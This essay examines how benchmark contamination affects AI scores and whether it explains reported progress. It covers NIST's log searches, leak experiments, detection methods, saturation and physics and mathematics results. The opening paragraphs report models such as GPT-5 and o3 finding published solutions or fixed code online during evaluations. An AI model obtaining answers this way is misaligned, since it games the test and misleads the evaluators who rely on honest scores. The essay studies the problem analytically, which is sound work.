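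In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US standards institute NIST, reported on a search of logs from the institute's past evaluations. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, some models had found published solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, some had looked up a later version of the software in which the bug was already fixed. Successful lookups made up at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. On Cybench, NIST found three cases by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models it examined. The institute calls this "solution contamination", a confusing name because it doesn't involve training data.

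Looking up answers can affect scores much more when the answers are easy to find. NIST also cites a test by Scale AI in which models did about 15% worse after the evaluators blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. NIST does not specify whether the models did worse on the whole test or only on the questions whose answers they had found.

BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts on the web, so evaluators can't simply cut off internet access. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered one score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.72% to 74.01% after better detection found nine more improper solutions. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic flagged 11 such solutions in a setup with several agents working together. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got eight of them right without the leaked answers. The corrected score was 86.57%,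 down from 86.81%.

### Private and refreshed benchmarks

After its trouble with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called for more benchmarks with privately written questions. It pointed to its own GDPval, for which professionals write tasks based on their fields and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI admitted this takes a lot of resources.

Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to check. As Zhang and colleagues note, outsiders have to trust one organization's judgment that the test is valid, unless it shares the questions with a third party they trust. The SWE-bench audits suggest that this trust is risky. Three experts reviewed each candidate task for the Verified version, and dozens of bad ones still got through. Those tasks were public, so anyone could read them and report problems, but similar mistakes in a private benchmark might go unnoticed for years.

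To test a company's model on private questions, an evaluator normally has to send them to the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues warn that the company could store the questions and train on them later. Evaluators can ask the company to promise not to, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI over FrontierMath, but they have little means of enforcing the promise.

A company's own benchmark can also be contaminated when the company supplies training data for the models it tests. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, runs a benchmark called CursorBench. According to Epoch AI, the tasks come from real sessions with the tool. In a footnote to its 2026 announcement of Grok 4.5, Cursor disclosed that an old copy of its code had accidentally ended up in the model's training data. It acknowledged that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench but could not tell how large. Cursor removed the code from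 the data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark.

The other main remedy is to update benchmarks regularly, as LiveBench does by adding new questions. This requires continued funding because each batch becomes outdated as newer models come out. Zhang and colleagues share Reisner's worry that changing the questions makes progress hard to track. CursorBench now has this problem. Cursor reports that a later model, Grok 4.7, scored 48.6% on version 4.1, which can't be compared directly with scores from earlier versions.

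## How much of the gain contamination explains, 2026

Suppose a model has memorized 30% of a benchmark's questions and gets 95% of those right. On questions it has never seen, it gets 60% right. Its score is the weighted average of the two:

score = (1 − c)a + cm

If a model answers 60% of unseen questions correctly, has memorized 30% of the test, and gets 95% of the memorized questions right, its score is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 95% = 70.5%, which is 10.5 points too high.

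A better model, with a = 70% and the same share memorized, scores 77.5%. The two models still rank in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from ten points to 7.5, because the better model would have answered more of the memorized questions correctly without memorizing them. Uniform contamination like this, which raises all models' scores by roughly the same amount, if anything makes progress look slower than it is.

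Contamination can change how models rank if some have memorized more of the test than others. If the weaker model had memorized 60% of the questions, it would score 81% and overtake the better one. Similarly, if the memorized share rises from 30% to 60% between two generations of one company's models while accuracy on the other questions stays at 60%, the score climbs from 70.5% to 81% with no gain in ability. For Reisner to be right that contamination produced the advertised gains, newer models must have memorized more of the tests than older ones.

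### Do leaked questions change the rankings?

If some models had memorized far more of a benchmark than others, rewording the questions should change the rankings. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this for 47 public models on MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks. Using existing results on 3,691 questions, they ranked the models once on the original wording and once on a paraphrase. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

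The method can detect contamination. The same data included versions of Llama 2 that another team had deliberately trained on test questions, and one of these fell 17 places on GSM8K when Xiao and Cheng switched to the paraphrases. Versions trained only on the benchmarks' official practice questions showed no such effect.

Each of the 47 models took four benchmarks, making 188 cases. In three of those cases, a model had a clear advantage over its peers on the original questions, whether Xiao and Cheng compared these with paraphrases or with newly written equivalents. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat had the largest advantage, on GSM8K, at 16.4 points in the comparison with paraphrases and 6.1 in the comparison with new questions.

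The first half of the paper's title goes further than these results. Xiao and Cheng measured each model's advantage against the median of the 47 models, so anything the models had in common canceled out. The rankings would look much the same whether every model had memorized a third of the questions or none of them. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method can't detect uniform contamination, and they rely on earlier research for the claim that it inflates scores.

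A correlation near 1 is also easier to get when the models differ widely in ability, as these did. A company's advertised one-point lead over a rival might still come from leaked questions. The models, such as Llama 3 and Phi-3, date from 2024 or earlier, before the reasoning models that Reisner dismissed became common.

In an essay, the Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to show which model is better, and as a certificate of how good a model is. Xiao and Cheng tested the first use. Ranking models correctly is not enough to measure progress, because a newer model can be better than an older one and still have improved much less than its score suggests.

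Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, is more worried about the rankings. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he warns that models have trained on different amounts of data similar to the test task, which skews comparisons and threatens the validity of rankings. This is compatible with the results for the 47 models, because training on similar material would help a model with both the original question and the paraphrase, so comparing the two would not reveal it. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and he has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws.

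### Leaking questions on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination directly by putting a test into the training data themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. Models trained on up to ten copies did about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

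The models had not learned any mathematics. When the team changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

A leak could also be detectable from the probabilities a model assigns to words without raising its score. After training on a single copy, most models assigned much higher probabilities to the words of the official solutions, but they still couldn't solve the problems.

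The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by commercial standards. For that model, 100 copies of the test would have made up about 2% of the training text, far more than would be expected by accident. Adding fresh text diluted the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of 100 can't be applied to commercial models.

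The collapse on reworded problems may not be typical either. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026, not the Singh who led the Chatbot Arena study) used 2,048 made-up programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and tested both on all of them. Every task could then be compared between a version that had seen the answer and one that hadn't, so the results can't be explained by the leaked tasks being easier.

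Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The models' accuracy rose from about 25%, the same as guessing, to only 28% to 36%, even though the training data repeated each answer dozens of times. So a model may see a question many times without memorizing it, and the 95% in the opening example is far from guaranteed. The size of the effect also depends on Singh's settings, such as the amount of randomness in the models' answers, so subtracting these points from a real benchmark score would be a mistake.

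Paraphrasing the tasks barely changed the average effect, which was 6.3 points either way. The models in the MATH experiment had memorized long solutions word for word, whereas Singh's had learned a fact that answered the question however it was phrased. This weakens Xiao and Cheng's main comparison, since a leaked fact would help equally with both versions of a question. Their newly written questions are a better safeguard. The ranking on those questions correlated at 0.972 with the original ranking, although the correlation was only 0.862 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages.

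### When practice questions resemble the test

Training on close equivalents of some test questions can also raise scores on other questions that never leaked. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes an experiment with MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. The researchers wrote four equivalents of each question in one half of the test and mixed these 500 examples with 9,500 clean ones. They trained Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on the mixture, and other copies of the same models on clean examples only.

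The contaminated models beat the clean ones by 13 to 17 points on the half of the test with equivalents in the training data, and still led by 10 to 11 points on the other half.

The formula at the start of this section treats every question as either memorized or unseen, so it can't account for training that also raises accuracy on unseen questions. Training did that here, but perhaps only on questions from the same benchmark, which the researchers call shallow generalization. Their evidence that it was shallow is fairly weak. Olmo 3 did not improve on a separate set of detective puzzles, but it was scoring barely above chance on them to begin with. In another experiment, they trained it on equivalents of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and its score on a different programming test rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program than shallow generalization.

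The researchers consider the amount of contamination in the MuSR experiment realistic. They found equivalents in Olmo 3's training data for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the matches. They estimated from the MBPP results that each test question had about four equivalents per 10,000 training examples.

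But one of those MBPP exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might set, so a large collection of code would very likely contain it. The researchers found no equivalents of the MuSR puzzles in the data they searched, so they used the MBPP rate instead, which produced a training set in which one example in 20 imitated a single benchmark. The 10 to 11 points therefore show what might happen to a test made of common exercises, but are a poor estimate for benchmarks in general. The researchers conclude that benchmark gains are confounded and partly shallow, "not that they are illusory".

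### Why the formula stays empty for commercial models

None of these experiments gives the share of questions that GPT-4.5 or any other commercial model has memorized. Without that share, nobody can calculate how much contamination added to a model's score.

Methods for detecting contamination from a model's behavior aren't reliable. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models, and the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. One method, CoDeC, shows the model an example from the same dataset before each question, which should help only if the dataset is new to the model. In a trial on four models with public training data, CoDeC flagged every dataset, including those the models had never trained on, so it was right exactly half the time.

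The best method got 28 of 32 answers right in the same trial. It compares the benchmark with similar text that the model has definitely not seen, which is hard to find for a commercial model. If the two texts differ in other ways, the method can wrongly indicate contamination.

An all-clear is no easier to interpret. As Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out, it may mean that the benchmark is clean or that the check was too weak to find anything. They give an approximation for the smallest leak that an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding:

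smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e√n)

Here n is the number of questions, and e is the difference between the detector's average readings for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. With 1,000 questions and e = 0.5, about 16% of the benchmark would have to leak. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve that share. Shihab and colleagues tested the approximation and found it unreliable for small samples, so these figures are only a rough guide.

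### Had progress stalled?

Reisner also suggested that chatbots might be near their peak. One possible sign is that the best models now get nearly the same scores on many benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call such benchmarks saturated in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 were highly saturated, and private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones.

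If leaked questions had pushed models to the top of the public tests, the private tests should have lasted longer. They didn't, so the models may have really mastered the tasks. But developers can also tune models to a familiar type of test without seeing its questions, and Akhtar and colleagues favor an explanation along those lines. The sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to support either explanation.

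Saturation, as Akhtar and colleagues measured it, also does not show that progress has stopped. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with a margin of error, so a benchmark could count as saturated whether its top five models all scored 30% or 99%. They admit that it is often hard to tell a solved test from a temporary lack of progress.

They also chose a wide margin of error, calculating it from the square root of the number of questions to keep very large tests from dominating the results. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counted as if it had 100. If the best model scored 90% on that test and the fifth-best 88%, they would call the test highly saturated, even though chance alone would almost never produce a two-point gap on 10,000 questions. When they used the actual number of questions instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category,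 out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less.

Scores can also cluster because the tasks are flawed, as probably happened on SWE-bench Verified, or because the marking is crude. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest tasks. The contest scores separate the top ten systems, but all ten tie when graded against the median human. In another test, models that tied under pass-or-fail marking differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity.

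Scores on some newer tests have risen steeply. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many fields. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. This rise is not enough to rebut Reisner's argument, because the questions are public and Fable was using tools, which may have let it look up answers. An enormous leak could also account for the rise. By the formula, a model that could really answer only 8% of the questions would score 74.2% if it had memorized about 76% of them and got 95% of those right.

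Questions with unpublished answers are better evidence. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research calculations from theoretical physicists who had not published the answers. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web access and 46 without it. In several cases the researchers first marked Astra wrong, then found that the experts had made the mistake.

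Many of the physicists made their problems by altering a published calculation, so that repeating the published answer would not work. One problem takes a calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the four-dimensional version. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 used the published five-dimensional formulas and got it wrong, while Astra got it right. Chandra and colleagues believe the leading models have memorized much of the physics literature, since they do nearly as well without web access, but physicists need that knowledge too.

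Some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers leaked. But a few leaks would not explain 46 correct answers out of 50. The team didn't test any models from early 2025, so the results don't show how fast models improved.

An answer can't leak into training data if nobody knows it yet. Chandra and colleagues note that AI has solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can.

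In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in computer science about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of values. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Training data could not have contained the proof before anyone had found it.

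AI progress had therefore not ended by March 2025, however contamination had affected the scores. But these are selected successes in fields where proofs can be checked, and they don't measure how much an ordinary chatbot has improved. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough on their own in theoretical physics, where someone first has to find a question worth calculating.
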